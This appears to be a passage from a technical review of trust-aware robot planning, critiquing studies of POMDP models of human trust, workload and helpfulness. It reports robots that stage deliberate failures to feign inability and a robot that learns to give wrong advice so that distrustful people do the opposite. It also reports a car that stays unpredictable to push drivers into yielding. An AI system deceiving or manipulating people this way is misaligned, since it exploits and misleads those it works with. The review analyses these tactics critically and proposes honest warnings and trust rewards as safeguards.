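For comparison, Chen and colleagues computed a policy that maximises trust. It begins with the glass, because people are likely to intervene before they see the robot drop it. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the task-maximising policy averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising one −1.65, according to the preprint. The journal version gives −1.33 and −1.67, a difference between the policies of about 0.1 standard deviations.

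The simulated people followed the same model that the planner used, so apart from solver error and chance, the policy that maximises task reward had to earn at least as much task reward as any other. In the simulation, a robot that pursued trust for its own sake lost little task reward. The simulation doesn't measure how much the staged failures contribute, because that would require comparison with a robot that has the same task reward but can't fail deliberately, and neither version of the paper reports that robot's score. No human participant worked with the robot that fails on purpose.

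### Calibration or deception?

Chen and colleagues describe the staged failures as calibration, which means matching people's trust to what the robot can do. This description is fair for the glass, because the robot is likely to drop it and a person who steps in is right to do so.

The robot misleads people by acting as though it can't pick up the bottles when it can. The model doesn't capture this because it uses a single number for trust in the whole robot, so the planner can reduce trust with the glass only by reducing trust in general. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest separate measures for different functions. With separate measures, well-calibrated trust would be high for the bottles and low for the glass, and the staged failures would make calibration worse for the bottles. The tactic seems deceptive, even though it leads the person to a true conclusion about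 the glass.

The tactic also depends on people not suspecting it. Chen and colleagues assume that human teammates "will not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose". Someone who learns that the robot sometimes fails on purpose has less reason to treat its next failure as evidence of what it can do, so the fitted effects of failure on trust might no longer apply.

An honest alternative is for the robot to warn the person that it usually drops glasses. In the fitted decision model, a person who believes this has p = 0.1 for the glass and lets the robot continue with probability S(−7.8), or about 1 in 2,400. If the person believed the warning, it would protect the glass better than any plausible loss of general trust, and the robot could still clear the bottles.

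Chen and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on warnings. The first is that their robot arm cannot speak, though a light or a small screen would be enough for a message this simple. The second, more serious reason is that people may ignore warnings. They point to Tesla drivers who take their hands off the wheel despite instructions, because the car has driven well for thousands of miles. But those instructions are general and go against the drivers' long experience, whereas a robot could give a specific warning just before it reaches for the glass. An experiment could show whether people would heed it. Mangalindan and colleagues' delivery robot sent its messages only after failures, so a planner that chooses between warning people and staying silent would need new data.

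### Giving the person's state a reward of its own

A designer who doesn't want the robot to lower trust for the sake of the task can add trust to the reward. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) tested this in simulation in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*. At each of 15 sites, a robot scans for threats and advises its human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. Accurate advice raises trust by less than wrong advice lowers it. Guo and colleagues considered that a person with low trust might either ignore the advice and use their own judgement or do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

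If the robot assumes that distrustful people do the opposite, and only the task counts, it learns to exploit them. When it detects a threat, it recommends going without the gear, so that the person puts it on. The bad advice lowers their trust further, which makes them more reliably contrary and so easier to steer. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus:

reward at site k = task reward + λ(k) if the robot's advice turns out to be correct

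with λ(k) = 80 ÷ (1 + e^(0.5k)). The bonus falls from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last. With it, the robot gives honest advice in most situations early in the mission, but it can still mislead a distrustful person at the last site.

The table shows the average task score when trust starts low, at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the robot's sensors are accurate. In every case, the robot assumes that distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends. Scores are negative because they add up lost time and injuries.

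| Robot's reward | If people do the opposite | If people use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Task plus bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |

The bonus for trust lowers the task score by 65 points if the robot's assumption about people is right. If the assumption is wrong, the bonus raises the score by 46, because the person doesn't do the opposite of what the robot advises and its bad advice only does damage. When trust starts high, at 0.67, the bonus makes almost no difference. A reward for trust can therefore also protect against errors in the model of the person, which is a good reason to include one even if the designer cares only about the task.

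The bonus for gaining trust discourages manipulation because only accuracy raises trust in this model. If flattery or hiding mistakes also raised trust, the bonus would encourage them too.

### Why the data cannot set the weight

The likelihood of a log does not depend on the weight w, the discount factor or the limit d, so every value of w fits the data equally well. More logs could help a designer estimate how much a rescue raises willingness, but not how many points that rise should be worth.

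The task reward contains the same kind of judgement. Guo and colleagues give a unit of injury a weight of 1 and a unit of time a weight of 0.2. At a site with a threat, wearing the gear scores −61 and going without it scores −110, so the person should wear it. If the weight on time were 0.4, the scores would be −121 and −120. Going in unprotected and getting hurt would then be the better outcome, even if the robot were certain of the threat. Observing how people respond to advice could not show which weight is right.

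Chen and colleagues suggest learning the reward from human demonstrations, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did with box positions. This would reveal the demonstrators' priorities, but someone must still decide whose priorities the robot should follow, since the factory manager and the worker beside the robot might give different demonstrations. A weight also doesn't carry over from one model to another, because a point on a seven-point trust scale and a move from L to H are different units. The trust and workload model in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) has a reward function specific to its task, and Zahedi and colleagues had to choose a weight for prosociality.

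Designers can make these choices easier to discuss by asking how much trust a task needs, instead of how much each extra bit of trust is worth. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) calls this "trust satisficing". Its proposed framework adapts the robot's behaviour to measured signs of trust and varies its autonomy so that people stay responsible for decisions that require value judgements.

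### Setting a limit instead

A requirement for "enough" trust can be written as a constraint. A constrained POMDP adds one or more costs to the usual model, each with a limit on its expected discounted total. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) solves such problems by searching for a multiplier λ. The planner maximises R − λC, where R is reward and C is cost, for the current λ. It then raises λ if the plan's cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under, keeping λ at or above zero.

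Suppose that in the rescue example the chance of leaving the person unwilling must not exceed 0.5 on average. The chance is 0.375 if the robot assists and 0.575 if it ignores them. The best policy is to assist at random 37.5 per cent of the time, which meets the limit exactly and loses 0.165 points. The multiplier is then 2.2, the weight at which assisting and ignoring score equally. The limit therefore implies a weight, and the designer can check afterwards whether that weight is reasonable.

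A weighted sum can't easily produce this compromise, because the robot switches from never assisting to always assisting as the weight rises past 2.2. This helps explain a result from Jamgochian and colleagues, who tried many weights on a navigation problem with a cliff. Their constrained planner earned more reward than the weighted planner did at the same level of cost, and they didn't have to search for a suitable weight.

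The limit is less strict than its usual name, "hard constraint", suggests. It applies to an average, so a robot can comply by treating some people well and others badly, as the robot in the example does. Jamgochian and colleagues add that their method is guaranteed to satisfy the limit only with unlimited computation, so a robot that must act quickly may exceed it.

An approximate model can also lead the robot to exceed the limit without detecting it. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study robots that remember only a window of recent actions and observations. If this shortens the calculation but makes the expected cost wrong by up to δ, planning with a limit of d − δ keeps the true value within the intended limit d. The error shrinks geometrically as the window grows, provided that old information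 steadily loses its influence on the belief. With γ = 0.9 and an influence that at least halves at every step, the guarantee requires a window of 11 steps to bring δ below 0.1. Lowering the limit in this way also makes sense for errors in a fitted model of a person, although δ is then much harder to know.

Limits can also apply to the belief at particular moments. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) planned routes for an automated car whose driver could take over at any time. The car had to visit three junctions in order, keep the driver's trust at 2 or above on a seven-point scale, and arrive with at least a 50 per cent probability that trust was 6 or more. The planner maximised the probability of meeting all these requirements.

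Twenty-one people drove two such routes and the shortest routes in a simulator. The trust-aware routes met the requirements in 85 per cent of drives and the shortest routes in 77.5 per cent, a difference of about three drives. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest. This is weak evidence of a benefit, and Yu and colleagues report no significance test. Their published formula for low trust is also mistaken, because it applies only when the probability of the lowest trust level is greater than 1, which is impossible. The requirement will have no effect unless the threshold is below 1.

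If the transition model overestimates how favourably people respond, the robot will calculate that it has met such a requirement when the driver's real trust is lower.

### BAIT: influence and trust under a task limit

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) puts the constraint on the task and has the robot optimise its effect on the person. The robot car repeatedly has to merge in front of the same human driver. If it always gives way, the driver learns that they can refuse to let it in.

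The model has two hidden variables. The driver's strategy changes quickly and describes how much they currently care about making progress compared with avoiding a collision. Their impression of the robot, φ, changes slowly over many encounters and ranges from 0 (they expect it to push in) to 1 (they expect it to yield). The impression shapes the strategy, and only the strategy directly affects how they drive. The robot tracks both with a particle filter, which represents its belief as a set of weighted guesses.

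When the cars are within 25 metres of each other, the planner minimises

β · influence cost + (1 − β) · trust cost

influence cost = 0.8(1 − h)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9h² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

where h is the driver's uncertainty about whether the robot will yield, from 0 to 1. If the driver is 95 per cent sure that it will, the influence cost is 0.59 and the trust cost is 0.07. If they have no idea, the influence cost is 0.05 and the trust cost is 0.93. "Influence" thus means keeping the driver guessing, and "trust" means being predictable and accommodating.

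The task limit covers collisions and failed merges. The planner samples 100 possible manoeuvres and predicts the mean and standard deviation of the task cost for each. If the mean plus one standard deviation exceeds 2.5, a penalty of a billion effectively rules out the manoeuvre. The planner then trades off influence and trust among the remaining manoeuvres, using a weight β. Mun and colleagues tested β = 0, β = 1, and an adaptive version that switches between them from one encounter to the next. The adaptive version uses influence when fewer than 60 per cent of the last five merges succeeded or when φ rises above 0.7, and trust otherwise.

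Simulated drivers yielded most to the influence version and least to the trust version, with the adaptive version in between. They yielded no more to a predictable but assertive variant than to the trust version. Mun and colleagues conclude that unpredictability is what makes drivers yield. But they programmed the drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive after a period of certainty, so this result largely follows from that assumption.

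The study with people is more informative. Thirty participants drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. They met each version in 20 consecutive merges and rated it on seven-point scales.

| Median rating | Trust version | Adaptive version | Influence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Participants increasingly took advantage of the trust version as the merges went on. They gave way to the adaptive version more than to the trust version (p < 0.01) and about as much as to the influence version (p = 0.811). They also trusted the adaptive version more than the influence version (p = 0.0128, threshold 0.0167). Switching therefore recovered some trust with no detectable loss of influence. But the adaptive version's median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and participants found it harder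 to anticipate than the trust version.

Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive version on a real vehicle, which merged in front of a human driver over ten encounters. The trial showed that the planner, which took about 0.11 seconds per step in simulation, is fast enough to use, but did not compare it with another controller.

Whether more successful merges justify losing two points of trust depends on whose interests count, and the driver who has to brake gets no benefit from the merge. The task limit doesn't protect that driver's comfort. A designer who wanted to protect it could instead set a limit on unease and allow as many merges as possible within that limit.

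## Does it work for trust and workload?

Two research programmes have fitted a model of trust and then tested it on new people. One began at Purdue University with a robot that varies how much it explains, and the other at Michigan State University with a robot that can ask for help. Both report benefits from adapting to the person, and we can use their published numbers to check how much of the benefit comes from tracking a hidden state.

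### Advice in a reconnaissance game

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, a person has to search 15 buildings as fast as possible. A robot surveys each building first and recommends light or heavy armour, and its recommendation is right 70 per cent of the time. Half the buildings contain gunmen. A search takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour adds a 20-second recovery.

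The robot's only choice is its transparency, meaning how much information it shows. At the low level, it gives its report and the recommendation. The medium level adds a bar with its sensor reading, and the high level adds seven thermal images from inside the building. The images help people spot bad advice but take time to study.

The model gives trust and workload two levels each. It infers trust from whether the person follows the recommendation, and workload from how long they take to decide. Both depend on the current recommendation, whether the previous recommendation was right, and the transparency. These three inputs have 12 combinations, so with four joint hidden states the full transition model would need 144 separate probabilities.

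The researchers cut this to 48 by assuming that trust and workload change independently of each other once the inputs are known. They also assumed that trust affects only compliance and workload affects only response time, so they could fit two small models separately. These assumptions rule out some plausible behaviour. For instance, the models can't represent an overloaded person becoming more likely to accept advice because they are too busy to question it.

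The data came from 221 people who each played three missions online, one at each level of transparency. The researchers removed 25 people who had taken more than about 40 seconds over any decision, which left 588 missions. They fitted the trust model with an extended Baum-Welch algorithm. They considered this method infeasible for workload because response times followed an ex-Gaussian distribution (the distribution of the sum of a Gaussian and an exponential variable). Instead, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate sets of parameters. Baum-Welch would have been awkward but possible, since a numerical search can carry out the M-step.

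In the fitted workload model, the average response takes 0.7 seconds at low workload and 3.0 seconds at high workload. Higher transparency usually makes people more likely to move from low to high workload. But reading seven images takes longer than reading none, even for someone who finds it easy, so a slow response at high transparency could reflect either the extra reading or high workload.

The trust estimates are more surprising, because a single response almost settles the belief about a person's trust. People in the high-trust state follow the advice with probability 0.98, and people in the low-trust state reject it with probability 0.997. Starting from 0.5, the belief in high trust rises above 0.99 if the person follows the advice and drops to 0.02 if they reject it. "High trust" here means little more than "accepted the latest recommendation", and a model that used only the last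 response, with no hidden state, would make nearly the same predictions.

The trust state also depends on what the robot recommends. The estimated probabilities of moving to high trust exceed 0.91 after advice to wear heavy armour and are lower after advice to wear light armour. The researchers attribute the difference to caution, which is sensible because wrongly wearing heavy armour loses only 4 seconds. But caution is a response to the risk at one building and needn't involve any change in how people regard the robot.

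People were right to be cautious. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30 per cent chance of gunmen, so following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour takes 7. Someone whose only information is this robot's recommendation should wear heavy armour every time.

### Three adaptive policies

The reward is a weighted sum of two penalties, both in seconds. The time that results from the choice of armour has weight ζ, and the time taken to decide has weight 1 − ζ. The researchers computed a policy for each of three values of ζ.

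| Weight ζ | Deciding time that counts as much as one second of search or recovery | When the robot shows the thermal images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 second | Never |
| 0.91 | 10 seconds | When high trust is very probable |
| 0.95 | 19 seconds | In more situations than at 0.91 |

Equal weights match the participants' goal of finishing quickly. The other two weightings suit missions where a correct decision matters more than a fast one. The researchers solved the model with QMDP, which ignores the value of information. That does little harm here because the observation model is the same at every level of transparency.

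A more serious problem is that the reward formula assumes people are as likely to reject good advice as bad advice, for a given recommendation and trust state. The thermal images are useful because they help people tell the two apart. Under the formula, the best possible time for 15 buildings is 105 seconds, achieved by wearing heavy armour in all of them. A person who caught every mistake would need about 75 seconds. The planner's estimate of the images' value therefore includes the benefit of people rejecting light-armour advice more often, but not the benefit of their rejecting it more accurately.

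Two further experiments tested the policies on new people, who again played three missions each. One, with 100 people, compared the policies with weights 0.50 and 0.95 against constant high transparency. The other, with 97 people, compared the policy with weight 0.91 against constant medium and constant high transparency. The analysis also included the fixed-transparency missions from the first experiment.

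People made the best decisions with constant high transparency and the worst with constant low transparency, but they responded faster with low or medium transparency than with high. All three adaptive policies fell between constant low and constant high transparency in both decision quality and response speed. With the 0.91 adaptive policy, people made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. The overall difference among the policies was highly significant.

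The experiments show that a designer can move the results towards accuracy or speed by changing ζ, but not that the robot needs to estimate trust to do it. A robot that showed the images at randomly chosen buildings, or whenever it recommended light armour (the advice that can get people hurt), would probably also get results between the two extremes. Either robot would have been a harder test for the adaptive policies than a fixed display.

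In the training data, transparency also stayed the same throughout a mission, but the adaptive robot could change it from one building to the next. The researchers acknowledge that these changes may themselves affect trust and workload, and suggest retraining the model on data that include them.

### The driving version

*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) applies the approach to a car that steers and brakes itself while the driver supervises. Transparency has two levels: the driver sees either the plain road or the road with augmented-reality boxes around the cars and pedestrians. The model estimates the driver's trust from whether they take over, and their workload from where they look.

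This time trust and workload can influence each other, because the next value of each depends on the present values of both. Sixteen people drove in the simulator, and ten of them produced usable eye-tracking data. The coupled model would have had 192 transition probabilities with every combination of inputs. Akash and colleagues used cross-validation and AIC to drop the inputs that did not help, which left 72, and fitted the final model from 1,000 random starts. Every driver appeared in both the training and test sets, so the cross-validation measures how well the model extends to other intersections, not to other people.

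The trust state can again be inferred almost directly from what drivers do, because they always take over when trust is low and almost never do when it is high. In the simulator, the automation resumed once the driver released the brake. In the model, a driver who releases the brake therefore counts as having regained trust, though they may only have decided that the danger had passed.

Akash and colleagues labelled the state with more scattered gaze "high workload". Drivers in that state looked more at pedestrians, the pavement and other parts of the scene. They also found that workload was higher at intersections with pedestrians. We would expect this, but it is weak confirmation of the label, since drivers can look at pedestrians only where there are some.

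In the fitted model, the boxes usually keep trust higher for longer and also raise workload. They keep trust high even when the car stops late or crosses the stop line, which Akash and colleagues count as low reliability. The researchers suggest that drivers can make better-informed decisions with the boxes. But the boxes may also make a car that drives poorly look competent, and we can't tell from takeovers alone which explanation is right.

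The planner's reward addresses that risk. It adds a point when trust and reliability are both high or both low, and subtracts a point when one is high and the other is low. Workload has no term of its own, so it counts only through its effect on trust. The discount factor of 0.96 applies to each video frame, at 25 frames per second, which gives an effective horizon of about one second. The driver's trust at the next intersection therefore has little effect on the planner's choice of action.

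### Workload from heartbeats

In *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction*, Singh, Roy and Chanel estimated workload from heart activity rather than from behaviour such as response times and gaze. Participants flew a simulated aircraft while helping a team of drones search a disaster area. The drones sent requests to look for people in photographs and to remember radio channels. The system could pass these requests on, or withhold them on the assumption that the drones could manage without help.

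Every six seconds, a classifier labelled workload as low or high from heart rate and heart rate variability. In an earlier study with 14 people, Singh and colleagues reached 75 per cent accuracy when they trained and tested on the same person and split the data at random. When they trained on the start of a session and tested on the end, as they would have to in real calibration, accuracy generally fell to chance. A classifier trained on other people did best in realistic use, at 59.8 per cent, and they used its error rates in the observation model.

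A POMDP can make some use of such a poor signal because it combines readings over time. If the classifier is 59.8 per cent accurate at both workload levels, six more "high" than "low" readings are enough to raise the belief that workload is high from 0.5 to above 0.9. Reaching that difference takes about three minutes on average. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that workload stays constant and that successive readings of the same heart make independent errors.

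Singh and colleagues set the workload transitions by hand. Their experiment kept each workload level for at least five minutes, or 50 readings, so they gave workload a 1 in 50 chance of changing at each step, whatever the system did. Holding back a request therefore can't lower workload in this model, and the system uses the workload estimate only to judge when a request is likely to harm performance. Singh and colleagues learned the performance transitions by counting them under each known workload condition in the earlier data, so this part needed no EM.

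Thirteen people flew one mission with adaptation and one without it. With adaptation, they reported significantly less mental workload, time pressure, frustration and effort, and they flew significantly better. But the adaptive system also gave them less to do. Holding back as many requests at random might have helped too, so the result is clearer evidence for giving busy pilots fewer requests than for using heart measurements to decide when to hold requests back.

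### When should a robot ask for help?

The second programme concerns the robot that picks objects off shelves under supervision. An earlier paper on this problem by Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, already treats trust as the hidden state of a POMDP. In the full study, the robot can try to pick up each object or ask the supervisor to do it by remote control. If the robot tries, the supervisor can let it continue or interrupt and take over.

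An attempt succeeds 97 per cent of the time with easy objects and 75 per cent with hard ones. To collect training data, the robot asked for help at random, on 10 per cent of easy trials and 33 per cent of hard ones. Identifying the model requires data from a varied policy like this one. Participants believed they could lose some of their $15 pay by performing badly, but everyone received the full amount.

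Mangalindan and colleagues used Baum-Welch to fit one IOHMM to the data from all 33 supervisors. People almost always let the robot continue with easy objects, whatever their trust. With hard objects, they did so with probability 0.94 at high trust and 0.43 at low trust. The table gives the estimated trust transitions, with the reported standard errors in brackets. A bad experience means a failure or an interruption.

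| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Easy object, success | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Easy object, bad experience | 0.29 (0.19) | 0.00 (0.56) |
| Easy object, robot asks for help | 1.00 (0.11) | 0.00 (0.34) |
| Hard object, success | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.64 (0.27) |
| Hard object, bad experience | 0.67 (0.07) | 0.12 (0.30) |
| Hard object, robot asks for help | 1.00 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.17) |

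The estimates in the left-hand column are fairly precise and make sense. A failure with an easy object damages trust more than a failure with a hard one. The estimates in the right-hand column are much less certain, probably because supervisors were seldom in the low-trust state. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with a hard object can repair trust, because it makes the robot seem careful. The estimate behind this is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. It is also almost the same as the estimate for a bad experience, so it doesn't show that asking for help repairs trust any better than a bad experience does.

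In at least one version of the paper, the standard-error formula omits the inverse of the information matrix. This is probably a misprint, since the reported errors are largest where data are scarce, and the printed formula would tend to make them smallest there. The normal approximation behind the errors is also unreliable for estimates of exactly 0 or 1.

Under the policy computed from these estimates, the robot never asks for help with an easy object, and it asks for help with a hard one unless its belief that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. If it is certain that trust is high and then fails with a hard object, its belief drops to 0.67. It then asks for help with the next two hard objects, after which its belief reaches 0.75 and it tries again.

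The robot learns nothing from those two requests, because a supervisor always helps when asked. Its belief rises only because the transition model contains the uncertain 0.13. If the true value were zero, the robot would go back to attempting hard objects even though the supervisor's trust had not recovered.

The belief update in the same version also predicts how trust changes after each event without correcting for whether the supervisor interrupted. If the belief is 0.8 and the supervisor interrupts an attempt at a hard object, the printed formula gives 0.56, while the full Bayesian update gives 0.28. Both values are below the threshold, but the robot would ask for help about four times before trying again with the printed formula and about seven times with the full update.

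### Is the hidden state trust?

Unlike the reconnaissance and driving models, this one has been compared with what participants said about their trust. After clearing each shelf, supervisors rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 10. Mangalindan and colleagues did not use the ratings in fitting. The median belief in high trust rose with the rating, and they fitted a smooth curve through the medians:

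belief = 0.885 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.184(rating − 2.93)))

They conclude that the hidden state is "isomorphic" to reported trust, meaning each value of one corresponds to a single value of the other.

The agreement between the model's beliefs and the trust ratings is encouraging but loose. The curve rises steeply from a belief of 0.46 at a rating of 3 to 0.81 at 5, then flattens, reaching 0.86 at 6 and 0.88 at 10. The model's belief is therefore almost the same for a mildly trusting supervisor as for an extremely trusting one. Nobody gave a rating of 0, 1 or 2, so the low-trust state can't be compared with ratings at the bottom of the scale. The curve also runs through medians, so it doesn't show how often the model is wrong about an individual.

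A supervisor who has just watched the robot drop something will probably give a lower rating, and the model's belief also falls after every failure. A count of recent failures might therefore track the ratings just as well, and would be a useful comparison.

The flat top of the fitted curve does not harm the robot's decisions. The threshold of 0.73 corresponds to a rating of about 4.2 on the curve, just below the neutral point. The robot mainly needs to recognise supervisors below the threshold, where the curve is steep.

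### Did tracking trust raise the score?

Mangalindan and colleagues tested the policy on 20 new people and kept the data from 18. Each person supervised two blocks of 20 easy and 20 hard objects, one with the trust-aware policy and one with a baseline that never asked for help, in random order. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the baseline. Participants also reported more trust after the trust-aware block than after the baseline block (p = 0.034), but a standard correction for the three comparisons made would require p below 0.017.

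We can compare these scores with the model's own predictions. The calculations below use rounded estimates, so they are approximate. The published expected rewards correspond to 3 points for a success, −4 for a failure, 0 for an interruption and 1 for asking for help. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is then worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. If b is the belief in high trust, attempting the object is worth

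1.25 × [0.94b + 0.43(1 − b)]

This equals the 1 point for asking when b is about 0.73, which is also the threshold from the full planning calculation. A myopic robot that tracked trust but planned only for the current object would therefore behave almost identically.

Planning ahead adds so little because trust can add few points in this task. The robot can expect 1.18 points from a hard object if the supervisor certainly trusts it, and can get 1 point by asking if the supervisor doesn't. Trust can therefore add at most 0.18 points per hard object, or 3.5 over the whole block. In the model, attempting a hard object also wins over a distrustful supervisor faster than asking does. Allowing for interruptions and failures, an attempt turns low trust into high with probability 0.29, compared with 0.13 for a request. The robot asks mainly because an interrupted attempt earns no points.

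| Policy | Predicted average score | Observed median |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 76 | 69 |
| Trust-aware | At most 79 | 84 |
| Always ask with hard objects | 76 | Not tested |

The upper limit of 79 assumes that trust stays high throughout, so no policy could be expected to exceed it. The model predicts a gain of about 3 points at most, but the gain in the experiment was 15. Comparing a median with an average should make a difference of less than a point.

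Higher trust than the model allows for can't fully explain the gap either. Even if no supervisor ever interrupted, the expected score would be only 81, because the robot fails with a quarter of the hard objects it attempts. Luck probably played a part. Under the model, the score for a single block has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the median of 18 blocks has a standard error of about 4. The gain exceeded the prediction by 12 points, or roughly two standard errors of the difference between the medians, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

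Another result suggests that people behaved differently with the two robots. The trust-aware robot collected more objects on its own than the baseline did, even though it sometimes asked for help instead of attempting an object. For the model to produce this result, the robot would have to attempt at least 87 per cent of the hard objects, or about 17 of the 20, with trust high throughout. It would then fail about four times on average and, under its policy, make about two requests after each failure. That is about eight requests, too many for it to still attempt 17 hard objects. Supervisors may have interrupted the baseline more than the first experiment suggested, or been more patient with a robot that sometimes asked for help.

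The experiment is good evidence that a robot should sometimes ask for help with hard objects, but a robot could do that without any model of trust by always asking for help with them. The experiment didn't test this rule, but its score is predictable because the supervisor's trust hardly affects it. It would earn 20 points for the hard objects and about 56 for the easy ones, which is more than the baseline achieved with real people and less than the trust-aware policy did. Chen and colleagues' table-clearing study has a similar gap, because it didn't test a fixed order of objects. Both untested rules depend only on the object's difficulty, which the robot can see.

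In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), the supervisor also has a second task. A supervisor who ignores the robot may therefore be busy rather than trusting it, so the model has to track engagement as well as trust.

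## Can a robot make people more helpful?

The trust experiments did not compare the planner with the simplest rule it had to beat, but Zahedi and colleagues did. They trained a robot to win goodwill in the rescue game, our first example of a hidden human state, and tested it against a robot that always helps. Their data and two related experiments give good evidence that people help more after a robot has rescued them. There is much weaker evidence that planning over a hidden state makes people help even more.

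### The token game

A person and a robot start each 90-second round in opposite corners of a grid with four rooms. Each player's tokens appear three at a time in one of the rooms. Every room has a red door for the person and a blue door for the robot, and the two doors swap colours whenever someone enters. If both doors are the other player's colour, the player inside is stuck until the other player enters. The designers arranged the doors so that one player gets stuck about 20 seconds into every round.

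In rounds where the person is stuck, the robot can help or carry on collecting. If it helps, it sets off after five seconds. In rounds where the robot is stuck, it can signal by making its room flash, or stay silent. Only the rounds where the robot is stuck reveal whether the person is willing to help, because a person locked in a room can't rescue the robot.

Participants knew that their partner was a robot. The tutorial did not mention that players could get stuck, and it did not describe the game as cooperative or competitive. Pay was fixed, so helping did not affect what participants earned.

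Each of the 540 people in the training data met one of four robots, whose behaviour stayed the same throughout.

| | Signals when stuck | Never signals |
|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 164 people | 177 people |
| Never helps | 104 people | 95 people |

Hu, Akash and colleagues collected the data in the top row first, for *Prosocial Acts Towards AI Shaped By Reciprocation And Awareness* (2024). They began with the 177 people. Many of those who had not helped said they hadn't noticed that the robot was stuck, so the researchers added the flashing and recruited another 164 people. Zahedi and colleagues later added the two robots that never help. Each person was randomly assigned one of the six schedules of rounds, but whether someone in the top row saw flashing was not random, and apparently neither was whether people met a helpful robot. Some of the difference between the four groups could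 therefore come from differences in who signed up at each time.

Signalling also means something different in the older data than in the model, where the robot signals only when it needs help itself. In the 2024 experiment, the room flashed when either player was stuck, so that people would not feel singled out as the one obliged to help. The flashing also drew attention to times when the person was stuck, and perhaps to the robot helping them.

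### What a rescue does to the next decision

Hu and colleagues published how often people helped, broken down by how many chances they had had and how many times the robot had already rescued them. These two counts together determine the round, so we can rearrange the rates to compare people at the same point in the game.

| Round | Rescues received so far | Helped, no flashing | Helped, with flashing |
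|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22% | 31% |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | 35% | 41% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 51% |
| 3 | 2 | 53% | 68% |
| 4 | 2 | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 2 | 55% | 68% |

Helping rises over the rounds, but even within the same round, people who have had one more rescue help more. The gap in round 2 is 10 percentage points in both versions, and in round 3 it is 9 points in one version and 17 in the other. Each comparison has only about 30 people in one group and 60 in the other, so none is convincing alone. However, all four gaps are in the same direction, and group membership was random here.

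Among those who helped, people whom the robot had freed in the previous round also came sooner, collecting about two fewer tokens before setting off. Reciprocity was the most common reason they gave for helping, at 41 per cent without flashing and 52 per cent with it.

A later experiment with a similar game gives a cleaner test. In *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents*, Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 401 people to six conditions with four rounds each. Everyone met a new partner in every round, either a robot or a replay of recorded movements presented as a human. In two of the conditions, people could help only robots in rounds 3 and 4. Robots had rescued them in both earlier rounds in one of these conditions, and nobody had rescued them in the other.

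| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued by robots in rounds 1 and 2 | – | – | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| Never rescued | 25.7% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 35.7% |

The rescued group helped more often, by 16 percentage points in round 3 and 19 in round 4. The robot they helped had done nothing for them, so they weren't repaying it. The effect was larger when the partner was supposedly human. Of those rescued by robots, 66.7 per cent helped in round 3 and 73.9 per cent in round 4, compared with 34.3 and 37.3 per cent of those never rescued.

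A rescue may also teach people how the game works. Hu and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have realised that walking into a room frees the person inside until they were freed themselves. Helping rose by 10 points over the four rounds even among people whom no one had rescued, which suggests that people do learn something like this. To check, the researchers removed 45 people who never helped and said they hadn't noticed or hadn't known how. The gaps became 20 and 24 points, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, although people's accounts of what they noticed aren't fully reliable.

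### Ten times the odds

Zahedi and colleagues report a much larger number. In a regression on all four groups, the robot's help multiplied the odds of human help by 10.42 (95 per cent interval 5.09 to 21.32). They write that participants were 10.42 times "more likely" to help, but an odds ratio can be far larger than the ratio of the chances. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives an example in which 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one label and 3 of 14 with another. The odds ratio is 13.4, but the first group was only 3.7 times as likely to make an error.

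The figure of 10.42 can't describe the raw difference between the groups. The two groups with a helpful robot took about 49 per cent of their chances to help. If the odds of helping were 10.42 times lower in the other groups, they would have helped about 9 per cent of the time. Yet 22 per cent of people in the 2024 experiment helped in the first round without flashing, before the robot had done anything for them.

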